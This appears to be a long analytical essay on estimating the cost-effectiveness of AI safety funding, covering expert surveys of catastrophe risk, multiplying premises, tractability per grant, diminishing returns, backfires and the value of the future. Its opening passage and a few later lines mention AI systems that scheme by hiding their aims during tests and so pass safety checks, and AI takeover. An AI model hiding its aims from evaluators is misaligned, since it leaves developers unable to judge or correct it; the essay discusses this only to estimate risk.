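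Entering 25% as p would therefore treat it as certain that developers build such a model within the period, use no better methods, fail to catch the scheming and then permanently lose control. To use invented numbers, if there is an 80% chance that developers build such a model with baseline methods, and a 20% chance that scheming, if it occurs, ends in catastrophe, then scheming contributes 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 4 percentage points, to p. The modeller still has to add the probability of catastrophe by other routes, because an AI that isn't scheming can also seek power. In the six-premise argument, the 25% bears mainly on the third premise, since a system that hides its aims in tests will look safe to deploy.

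### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the newest large set of expert forecasts, collected from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Panel members estimated the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of people die within five years. If progress is slow and AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, the median forecasts are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median forecasts are 1%, 5% and 10%.

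To get a single p from these forecasts, a modeller has to decide how likely each scenario is. Giving each a 50% chance, as an illustration, puts the risk at 6% by 2100. The forecast outcome also differs from AI catastrophe, because it includes disasters that most people survive and excludes a loss of control in which few people die. The same survey gave a 62% chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Using that figure as p would require a smaller V, because such an event could be far less severe than an AI catastrophe.

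People who work on extinction risk give higher estimates. The 59 respondents at the February 2026 summit gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, and respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which in their view might not make the future bad. Another didn't count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence.

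Users of the forecasting site Metaculus give much lower estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites their mean estimate from March 2026, which was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points.

Many models and articles still rely on older surveys. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability of AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A version limited to the next 100 years had a mean of 14.4%. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, according to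 *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ* still described the results as coming soon.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The headline results in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cover extinction from all causes, so a modeller who used them as the probability of AI catastrophe would be counting nuclear war and pandemics as AI risk. For extinction from AI alone, the middle 90% of participants' answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even after excluding seven people who answered zero.

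The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the concerned group's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20% and the sceptics' as 0.12%. The definition included only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million. One commenter objected that this covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI, because an AI takeover could leave a booming economy and some surviving humans.

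| Group | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI | By 2100 | About 3% (from means) |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | Before 2100 | 25% (median) |
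| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | No end date | 5% (median) |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction, any cause | By 2100 | 6% (median) |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction, any cause | By 2100 | 1% (median) |

Estimates of AI catastrophe risk depend heavily on who gives them. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. After the 2026 summit results came out, a commenter complained that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for sharing a particular set of views, and that some of the most prominent proponents of those views had written the recommended reading. The people who have thought longest about AI risk are often those who initially found the arguments convincing, so their higher estimates may reflect knowledge, selection or both.

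The wording of the question can matter even more. When researchers changed it, the general public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Experts may be less easily swayed, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction that could show which group to trust. On these figures, a modeller could defend any probability of catastrophe by 2100 from about 2% to 25%, and would need a strong argument of their own to go far outside that range.

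### Converting between periods

Models such as the CCM use a yearly risk, while most estimates cover decades. If the risk is the same every year, the conversion is:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A probability P over n years is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% covered the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, so the yearly risk is 1 − 0.95^(1/49), or about 0.1%. An estimate of 10% over the same period gives about 0.2%.

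A yearly probability can also be converted into a cumulative one. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, started from a 4% yearly chance of a severe pandemic and got 1 − 0.96^10, or 33.5%, over ten years. Multiplying 4% by ten would give 40%, because it counts decades with two pandemics twice. For small risks, simply multiplying or dividing by the number of years introduces little error. Dividing Carlsmith's 5% by 49 years gives about 0.1% a year, as the exact calculation does.

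A bigger problem is the assumption of constant risk. Carlsmith's argument puts almost no risk in the years before anyone can build APS systems, so spreading the 5% evenly puts some of it in years when the catastrophe could not have happened. Suppose a project reduces AI risk only from 2027 to 2036. At a constant 0.1% a year, the risk in that decade is about 1%. If the whole 5% falls within the decade, the risk that the project could reduce is five times as large.

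The 2026 expert medians for rapid progress also suggest that the risk is uneven, at about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year from then until 2100. This calculation is rough, because the median answers for different dates may come from different people. A modeller who converts only the 2100 figure gets about 0.14% for every year, which understates the risk before 2050.

### Whether multiplying premises makes the answer too low

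Several reviewers suspected that Carlsmith's method biases the result downward, a problem critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. They may also fail to fully imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true. For example, if developers have already deployed dangerous systems and failed to control them after a trillion dollars of damage, their failure is evidence that they will fail again.

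Suppose six premises each have a true conditional probability of 99%. The conclusion is then 94% likely, but someone who never assigns any premise more than 90% will estimate at most 53%.

The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For instance, a company might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in the second premise. Carlsmith accepted this and called his result a lower bound. In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter noted that a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 means 95% confidence that none will happen, and thought that was far too high.

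Carlsmith replied that estimating the conclusion directly can also mislead, because it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He deliberately kept the versions consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference.

Splitting the problem into steps can also raise the estimated risk. Soares thought that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. If avoiding catastrophe takes five successes, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of survival is only 33%, though this arithmetic doesn't establish which list of steps is right.

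A partial test is to compare people's overall estimates with the product of the probabilities they gave each premise. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, while his product was 44%. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, while their product was 0.2%, although some of that gap may come from combining their answers to each premise separately. In a 2022 survey of 42 people that used similar premises, the two methods gave roughly the same result. The bias therefore looks real for some people but modest, perhaps a factor of one to five. The reviewers' overall estimates differ by a factor of more than three million, so correcting the method would leave most of the disagreement.

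### Froolow's simulation

That 2022 survey comes from Froolow's essay "'Dissolving' AI Risk", which argues that people overestimate AI risk because they ignore their uncertainty about each premise. Froolow adapted Carlsmith's argument but dropped the 2070 deadline and assumed that someone invents advanced AI. The respondents came from online communities interested in AI risk, and 14 of the 42 described themselves as experts.

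Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations. Each picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each premise, and multiplied the answers together. Without the simulations, the survey gave a risk of 18.7%. In the simulations, just over half of the results were below 3%, while about one in 20 were 50% or higher. The mean was about 9.6%. Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds, which averages the results on a logarithmic scale and so is closer to a typical result.

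The typical result falls below the mean because one improbable premise makes the whole product small, even if the others are highly probable. Suppose two premises each have a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, so the median is 9% and the mean is 25%. With four such premises, the median is 0.8% and the mean is 6.25%.

In these examples, uncertainty does not lower the mean. Entering 50% for both premises and ignoring the uncertainty also gives 25%. When the probabilities of the premises vary independently, the mean of their product equals the product of their means.

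Froolow's mean fell for a different reason. People who are pessimistic about one premise are often pessimistic about the others, and the simulation broke that link by mixing answers from different people. When Froolow instead multiplied each respondent's own answers, the mean was 17.3% and the geometric mean of the odds was 2.3%. Mixing therefore cut the mean by nearly half, and most of the remaining drop to 1.6% comes from the choice of average.

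In one commenter's example, Aida gives each of six premises a 10% probability and Bjorn gives each 99%, so their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%. If each is equally likely to be right, the risk is 47%. Mixing their answers premise by premise gives a mean of only 2.6%, because most combinations include several of Aida's low numbers. The geometric mean of their overall odds gives 0.4%. When people disagree because they have different pictures of how AI will develop, keeping each person's answers together makes more sense than mixing them.

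An expected-value model should use the mean risk. Suppose a donor thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or 20%, and a grant would remove a hundredth of it either way. The grant lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The average reduction is 0.101 percentage points, a hundredth of the mean risk of 10.1%. Using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a risk of about 2.2%, would understate the benefit by a factor of almost five. If tractability or the value of the future also depends on how high the risk is, the modeller should calculate the benefit separately for each case and average the results.

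Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean for combining several forecasters' answers into one probability, and commenters on the essay cited tests in which it did better than the simple mean. That argument no longer applies once a modeller has a range of possible values for p and wants to calculate an expected benefit.

Froolow considered the distribution more important than any average, and thought funders should spend more on finding out whether the world is low-risk or high-risk. In the survey, the most informative premise about out-of-control AI was whether misaligned AI could permanently disempower humanity. Self-described experts put the chance that people would fail to contain such an AI at about 75%, and everyone else put it at about 50%. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also differed most on this premise, at 40% and 5%. Better evidence on containment could therefore change p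 more than another survey of overall estimates.

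## How much risk a grant removes

Far fewer people have tried to estimate tractability, the share of AI catastrophe risk that a given amount of money removes, than the probability of catastrophe itself. Most tractability figures are guesses, and they come in two forms that respond very differently when a user changes the risk input.

### Absolute and relative reductions

A relative reduction is a share of the existing risk, and an absolute reduction is a number of percentage points. A 1% relative reduction lowers a 5% risk by 0.05 percentage points, to 4.95%, but lowers a 0.4% risk by only 0.004 points, to 0.396%.

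The basic formula uses a relative reduction, f, so the benefit is proportional to the risk, p. If a donor raises their estimate of the risk from 0.4% to 5%, the same grant becomes 12.5 times as valuable in the model. A model that starts from an absolute reduction doesn't use p. If the user enters a reduction of 0.004 percentage points, the benefit is the same whether the risk is 0.4% or 50%.

An absolute figure can be reasonable, but the same absolute cut is a larger share of a smaller risk. A cut of 0.004 percentage points is 0.08% of a 5% risk and 1% of a 0.4% risk. Someone who lowers p without changing the absolute figure is therefore assuming that the grant works better, in relative terms, against the smaller risk. If p is low enough, the figure becomes impossible, since no grant can take 0.004 points off a risk of 0.001%.

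*Introducing Impact List* (2026) describes a website that models risk reduction in absolute terms and ranks 73 wealthy philanthropists by the good their donations do. For work on extinction risks, the site takes the cost of lowering the probability of a catastrophe by one in a million, then multiplies by the number of people affected and the welfare at stake. The probability of the catastrophe itself is not an input, so a user who thinks AI is nearly harmless has to raise the cost per one-in-a-million reduction by hand to move AI safety donors down the ranking.

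*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* assumes that spending $1 billion a year for a century would cut existential risk by one hundredth in relative terms, from 1% to 0.99%. On the same assumption, a 10% risk would fall by 0.1 percentage points, ten times as much.

### What people would pay for 0.01 points

In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), Linch Zhang asked other effective altruists how much their movement should pay to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Zhang counted as existential any event that would permanently leave the future worth less than half of what it could have been, so the question isn't limited to extinction or to AI.

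Zhang was comfortable with funding work that cost about $100 million per 0.01 percentage points of risk removed, if the estimate was solid. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned weakly against funding the work but favoured more research into it, and at prices far above $10 billion, Zhang opposed funding it. A price like this can rule out some causes before anyone estimates their tractability. If the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike this century is one in a million, removing it completely lowers the total risk by 0.0001 percentage points, which is worth $1 million at Zhang's first price.

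Zhang reached the $100 million figure by working backwards from a project that people had come to see as worth funding within the previous few years. Zhang took the project's implied price and adjusted it for personal optimism about the project and for the money likely to reach the movement. Zhang declined to name the project.

The people who replied used a variety of methods.

- One assumed that the movement had $50 billion and guessed how much existential risk over the next 100 years would rise if it lost some of it. The guesses were 10% if it lost nothing, 10.13% if it lost $2 billion and 17% if it lost everything. A rise of 0.13 points for $2 billion works out at $154 million per 0.01 points.
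- Another began with $50 million, then imagined taking money away from existing organisations in exchange for a lower risk. That felt like a bad trade at $100 million, and the estimate fell to about $25 million of well-directed funding.
- A third took somebody else's belief that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on existential risk, were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as global health grants. That implied a price of $34 million to $340 million. The respondent called this a wrong method, because it starts from the conclusion.
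- A fourth gave a gut estimate of $1 billion.

Several others estimated the value of a risk reduction instead of its cost. If saving a life costs $5,000, then saving 0.01% of 7 billion people is worth $3.5 billion. That is the most a donor should be willing to pay for the reduction, but the donor also needs to know whether any grant could achieve it for that amount.

In September 2022, Zhang added a warning that the figures were off the cuff, that the true price was probably higher, and that too many people might build on them.

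### Counting research years

A modeller can avoid guessing how much risk a grant removes by measuring its intermediate outputs, the results that come before any reduction in risk. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an older review posted in July 2026, compares ten ways to set a threshold for grants. It rates randomised trials as impossible and a direct estimate of the risk reduction as feasible with effort. It recommends estimating intermediate outputs and advises against relying much on what other funders pay.

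The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, took the intermediate route in 2023 with models of programmes that bring people into the field. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in "quality-adjusted research years". One such year is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs). The model estimates how many participants become researchers, how able they are, and how relevant their work is, then subtracts what they would have done without the programme.

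For each $1 million, research stipends for undergraduates produced 340 of these years, a student group at a top university 140, and a summer course 19. The Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high school students, produced 4.7. Paying an exceptionally productive scientist directly for a year produced the equivalent of 170.

One of the most influential inputs was the assumption that research is worth 20% less for each year it lies in the future. The stipends scored 18,000 and Atlas 340 before adjustments for this discount, for changes in productivity over a career and for people leaving the field. The Center took its inputs from surveys of people who run such programmes and from its own staff. It calls them "first-pass guesses", mostly entered after "a short moment of thought", and says it had not discussed the Atlas figures with that programme's key organisers.

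These models don't estimate tractability, because nobody has measured how much risk a year of research removes. If each year removed a millionth of the risk of AI catastrophe (an invented figure), $1 million would remove 0.034% of the risk if spent on stipends and 0.0005% if spent on Atlas. If the true figure were a tenth as large, both percentages would fall tenfold. Stipends would still remove more risk than Atlas, but AI safety would look ten times less cost-effective relative to malaria nets. The method is therefore much more useful for choosing among AI safety programmes than for comparing causes.

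### Resilient foods against AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much risk a grant removes. It compares AI safety with research on foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, which could keep people alive if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. Its estimate for AI safety, using average inputs, is as follows.

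1. The risk of AI catastrophe over the next 100 years is about 5%.
2. About 500 people will be working on AI safety by the time anyone develops dangerous systems.
3. Doubling the total amount of their work would avert another 3% of the bad scenarios, with a range from 0.1% to 10%.
4. Each person who joins now eventually leads others to join, for a total of 2.3 researchers.
5. A researcher costs $6 million over a career.

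If 500 extra researchers avert 3% of the bad scenarios, each averts 0.006% on average. Because returns diminish, the first researcher averts about 1.4 times the average. The people who follow bring the total to about 0.019%. If the risk is 5%, this lowers it by about 0.001 percentage points for $6 million, or roughly $60 million per 0.01 points. The full simulation draws every input from a range, and in 90% of runs the cost per 0.01 points fell between about $10 million and $5 billion.

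The result depends mostly on the third input. Its range spans a factor of 100, and no experiment or survey supports it. The structure comes partly from one of the Oxford Prioritisation Project's 2017 models.

The estimates for food have problems too. Denkenberger and colleagues sent a survey to 32 researchers and got eight replies, two of them from the paper's own authors. They acknowledge that affiliates of ALLFED, which ran the survey and works on resilient foods, may have biased the answers in favour of that work. A second version of the model used Sandberg's inputs instead. The two versions gave an 84% and a 93% chance that the 100 millionth dollar spent on resilient foods does more good than a dollar spent on AI safety after the first $3 billion.

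The AI side of this comparison uses a relative reduction, so it depends on p. In the survey version, that 100 millionth dollar was on average six times as cost-effective as AI safety. If the risk of AI catastrophe is 20% instead of about 5% and nothing else changes, it is less than twice as cost-effective.

On a common scale, the outside estimates look like this.

| Estimate | Method | Cost per 0.01 points |
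|---|---|---|
| Zhang's bar for funding, 2021 | Working backwards from one project | $100 million |
| Replies to Zhang | Intuition and rough sums | $25 million to $1 billion |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, AI safety | Simulation with mostly guessed inputs | $10 million to $5 billion |
| Impact List, 2026 | Language models' synthesis of earlier research | About $120 million |
| *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* | Assumed effect of $1 billion a year | $100 billion |

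Several of these figures lie near $100 million, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been produced independently. The people answering Zhang belonged to the same movement and could read one another's replies. *Introducing Impact List* says that the language models behind the site's estimates rely heavily on existing research by effective altruists. The one figure far from the rest shows that a modeller can easily choose a different assumption, and no measurement exists to refute it.

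### Diminishing returns

*Expected impact of a career in AI safety* gave the alignment research community a 10% chance of averting disaster, in the scenarios where its work matters, and divided that by the expected number of researchers. A commenter pointed out that this gives the average effect of a researcher instead of the marginal one, which is usually smaller, because 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would. The commenter suggested assuming a fixed reduction in risk for each doubling of effort.

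Suppose a community of 1,000 people has a 10% chance of averting disaster, an average of 0.01 percentage points per person. Growing from one person to 1,000 takes about ten doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount, it adds about one point. The last doubling adds 500 people, who contribute 0.002 points each, a fifth of the average.

The logarithmic assumption is that the total reduction in risk grows with the logarithm of cumulative spending S, so the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/S. Going from $10 million to $20 million then does as much good as going from $3 billion to $6 billion, and a dollar added at $10 million does 300 times as much good as one added at $3 billion. Denkenberger and colleagues got their factor of 1.4 from the same assumption, because over a doubling of effort the first unit does 1/ln 2, or 1.44, times as much good as the average unit.

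The assumption that each doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk is convenient, but it must be wrong in places. It makes the first dollar infinitely valuable, and enough doublings would remove more than all of the risk. A modeller can fix the second problem by having each doubling remove a fixed share of the remaining risk. If that share is 3%, a thousandfold increase in spending, or about ten doublings, leaves 74% of the risk.

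Returns might also increase over some range. A safety method that prevents a takeover only when every leading developer uses it may achieve little until the last one adopts it. The Center for AI Safety says its models leave out such threshold effects.

Estimates go out of date quickly as funding grows. Denkenberger and colleagues cited spending on AI safety of about $10 million a year, with more than $1 billion already pledged, and considered a total of $3 billion conservative. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* said that AI safety saves present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities do, but only for roughly the first $3 billion. Total spending before anyone builds dangerous systems now looks likely to well exceed that, especially if it includes the pay of safety staff at AI companies. If the total reaches $30 billion, the next dollar is worth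 a tenth of what it is at $3 billion under the logarithmic assumption, so a cost of $60 million per 0.01 points rises to $600 million.

How much risk a grant removes depends on all the money that will ever go to the problem in time to matter. Expected future funding therefore lowers the value of a grant made today, even if little has been spent so far. The exception is work that has to happen early, such as training the people who will later spend the larger sums.

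Other inputs have moved in the opposite direction. Denkenberger and colleagues counted each new researcher's whole career as a cost of the grant. If AI can do most jobs by about 2033, as the attendees of the 2026 summit expected, a donor would need to fund only seven years of each researcher's work instead of several decades. More capable AI systems are also better subjects for research. Nobody has good evidence on how far these changes offset the growth in funding, so multiplying a 2021 cost estimate by a single correction factor will not bring it up to date.

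### When safety work does harm

Some safety work makes AI more dangerous. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of safety research, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell, which brought more money into AI development. If a grant makes dangerous systems arrive a year earlier, everyone else working on safety has a year less to prepare. A grant can also pay for a test that a dangerous system passes, and the result may reassure a company that should have waited.

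Impact List gives donations to AI capabilities research a negative value, but a donor cannot always tell in advance whether a project will advance capabilities.

Suppose a grant has a 70% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 points and a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.7 × 0.01 − 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.004 points, which is 40% of the reduction from a grant that always works. In general, if the harm is as large as the benefit and has probability q, the expected benefit is 1 − 2q times what it would be if the grant always worked.

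The size of the harm matters as much as its probability. In this case, a harm twice as large as the benefit leaves only 10% of the expected benefit, and one two and a third times as large leaves none. With the CCM's milder default for backfires, 61% of the benefit of its AI megaproject remains.

Cutting the expected benefit to 40% of its original size is a small change compared with a hundredfold uncertainty about tractability. The possibility of harm becomes decisive when q is close to 50%. The expected benefit falls to 2% of its original size if q is 49%, and if q is 51% the grant does harm on average, which is an enormous harm when billions of lives are at stake.

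Some philosophers argue that donors are in this position. An action has countless later consequences, which may be good or bad and may be larger than its intended effect. If the unknown consequences are equally likely to be good or bad, they cancel out in expectation and a donor can ignore them. The problem is harder when there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad consequences and no way to weigh them, which philosophers call complex cluelessness. For example, safety research might prevent a takeover, but it might also speed up the race to build systems capable of one. If a donor can say only that q is between 40% and 60%, the expected benefit is between −20% and +20% of its original size, and the donor can't use the model to decide whether to fund the grant.

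One reply is that donors have to act anyway, and that treating the grant as worthless means assuming its good and bad effects balance exactly, which is a strong claim. If the best guess for q is 45%, the grant keeps a tenth of its value, which may still be a lot. This reply works for donors who are willing to act on a best guess, but it doesn't help those who think picking 45% over 55% would be arbitrary.

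Denkenberger and colleagues accept that complex cluelessness applies to their subject, but think the net effect of either kind of work is unlikely to be negative. They add that both could do harm and neither is obviously more likely to, so leaving harm out should not bias the comparison. This is a weak defence of their own model. They took a few per cent off the benefit of resilient foods because a backup food supply might make governments less careful about nuclear war, but made no similar deduction on the AI side for speeding up AI development. The defence is even weaker in a comparison with malaria nets, because trials have shown that the nets' main effect is good.

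A donor can narrow the range of q for a particular project even when q for the whole field is unclear. A grant to make models follow instructions better could speed up development in an obvious way, while there are few obvious ways that a grant to study whether models hide their aims could do so. Using one backfire rate for all AI safety work leaves out this difference.

### Whether high risks are harder to reduce

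The basic formula multiplies p by f as if they were independent, but the facts that make AI catastrophe likely may also make it hard to prevent. If AI systems reliably hide their aims and companies refuse to slow down, p is high and a $10 million research grant probably achieves little.

In an invented example, the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 40%. A grant removes one hundred-thousandth of the risk in the low-risk world and one millionth in the high-risk world. Multiplying the average risk, 21%, by the average fraction removed gives an expected reduction of about 1.2 in a million. Calculating the reduction in each world and then averaging gives 0.3 in a million, so ignoring the link between the risk and the fraction removed overstates the benefit almost fourfold. If the two fractions are swapped, ignoring the link understates the benefit by nearly half.

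A higher risk could mean either a higher or a lower f. If the risk is low because alignment is easy, f is close to zero there too, because developers will solve the problem anyway, as Derek Shiller argues about the CCM's megaproject. On that view, grants are most useful when alignment is moderately difficult.

One simple approach is to assume that a grant lowers the odds of catastrophe by a fixed proportion, s. If s is small, the grant reduces the probability of catastrophe, p, by about s × p × (1 − p). When p is small, this reduction is roughly proportional to p, so raising p from 1% to 2% almost doubles the benefit. Raising p from 5% to 50% increases the benefit only about fivefold, and raising it from 50% to 95% cuts the benefit by about four fifths. Somebody who is nearly certain of catastrophe should therefore expect less from an ordinary grant than somebody who thinks the chances are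 even.

If f is inversely proportional to p, then p × f is constant and the grant removes the same number of percentage points at every level of risk. Modellers who use absolute reductions implicitly assume this. It might hold over a limited range, but nobody has shown that it does. They should therefore record the value of p that each figure's author had in mind, and reconsider the figure whenever p changes. Most of Zhang's respondents did not state the value of p they had in mind.

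## What avoiding a catastrophe is worth

The remaining input to the basic formula is V, the value of avoiding the catastrophe. It depends mainly on whose lives the model counts. Compared with counting only people alive now, adding the next few generations makes V about five times larger. Including everyone who might ever live can make it thousands or millions of times larger, but only under certain assumptions about later risk.

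### People alive now

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend far more on catastrophic risk even if we give no weight to future generations. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. On these figures, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

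They then run a standard government cost-benefit test.

1. A package of measures against all three dangers costs less than $400 billion over a decade. Up to $10 billion of that is for AI safety and governance.
2. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. Each American's chance of dying falls by about 0.055 points, which saves an average of 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million.
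4. US agencies put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million for each life saved on average, so the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think cutting the risk by 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which makes the benefits more than five times the costs. With a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

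This calculation does not use the 17% risk estimate, because the benefit depends on the absolute reduction in risk. The estimate matters only for judging whether that reduction is believable. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is about 5% of the decade's risk, and 0.5 points is 27%. The larger cut is a lot to expect from a package that spends more than 90% of its itemised budget on pandemics. Ord's 3% estimate for pandemics works out at only 0.3% a decade, although Shulman and Thornley think pandemics that kill billions without ending civilisation add to the risk.

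It is also much easier for the package to pass a government's test than to beat malaria nets on cost per life saved. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 5 million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each, and cutting it by 0.5 points would lower the cost to $16,000 each. If nets save a life for $5,000, they do more good per dollar than the package in both cases. The AI part of the package might do better than the rest. Spending $10 billion on AI would match nets if it reduced the risk by 0.04 points.

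In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones treated the problem as a choice between consumption now and safety later. He assumed a one-time risk that AI kills everyone ten years from now. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. This case values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

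The model's best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, compared with 8.3% if the risk is 0.5% and 23.2% if it is 2%. Spending rises less than threefold when the risk quadruples because each extra dollar removes less risk and takes away consumption that people value more. Giving weight to one future generation as large as today's population raises the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5%. In 10 million simulations with risks between 0% and 2%, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Jones more cautiously recommends spending at least 1% of GDP, which for the United States is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026).

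The larger figures don't fit the paper's own value of life. At $10 million a life, removing one percentage point of risk is worth $100,000 per person. The baseline plan costs about $134,000 per person over ten years and removes a third of a point, which is worth about $33,000. The mismatch seems to arise because the model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but compares it with ten years' income as if that were one year's. Dividing the value of a life by ten to correct for this reduces the best level of spending at a 1% risk to zero. Spending then becomes worthwhile above a risk of about 2.4%, and it takes a 5% risk to justify spending 8.3% of GDP, the level Jones gives for a 0.5% risk.

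Jones's assumption about tractability has a large effect in the opposite direction. If spending a year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, reduces the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, each 0.01 points costs about $1.2 trillion. Linch Zhang's bar for funding was $100 million for the same reduction. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $330 billion to Americans alone, so anyone who thinks it can be bought at Zhang's price should want governments to pay it, whatever they think of the rest of Jones's model.

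### The next few generations

In 2023 Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities tested what she called the common-sense case for reducing existential risk. It counts only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until the grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren of today's young adults have died. It assumes that the population and the quality of life stay near today's levels.

Eight billion people living for 150 years is 1.2 trillion life-years, and 0.01% of that is 120 million. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, it buys about 120 life-years per $1,000. Duffy applied a more detailed version of this calculation to twelve hypothetical $100 million projects, which differed in their chance of having any effect, their chance of backfiring and the size of their effect. The table compares five of them with bed nets and hen welfare campaigns.

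| Use of the money | Average risk removed per $1 billion | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 10 ("implausible") | 0.72 points | 8,525 |
| Hen campaigns, Rethink Priorities' moral weights | | 1,132 |
| Scenario 7 ("possible yet not conservative") | 0.072 points | 844 |
| Scenario 4 ("plausible but less conservative") | 0.016 points | 188 |
| Scenario 3 ("plausible but less conservative") | 0.008 points | 88 |
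| Hen campaigns, much lower moral weights | | 73 |
| Malaria nets | | 19 |
| Scenario 1 ("extremely plausible and conservative") | 0.002 points | 13 |

A project has to reduce risk by about 0.015 points per $1 billion to be ten times as good as nets. That is $670 million per 0.01 points, well above Zhang's $100 million and within the range that Denkenberger and colleagues calculated for AI safety. Matching nets takes about a tenth of that reduction per dollar, or $6 billion per 0.01 points. Beating the hen campaigns is much harder. With Rethink Priorities' moral weights, only the most extreme of the twelve scenarios was more than ten times as good as the campaigns.

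Duffy acknowledged that some assumptions favour existential risk projects. In every scenario, a $100 million project has at least a 20% chance of changing the risk, while in the CCM's default settings a project costing at least $8 billion has a 2.7% chance. Like Shulman and Thornley, Duffy entered absolute reductions in risk, so the risk input doesn't affect these results.

### The whole future at constant risk

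The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, showed in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that a higher risk does not necessarily make prevention more valuable when a model counts the whole future.

Suppose each century of human life is worth v, each carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing has value after extinction. If humanity is certain to survive this century, it gets v now, plus (1 − r)v on average from the next century, (1 − r)²v from the one after, and so on. The sum is v/r, so surviving this century is worth 5v if the risk is 20% a century and 50v if it is 2%.

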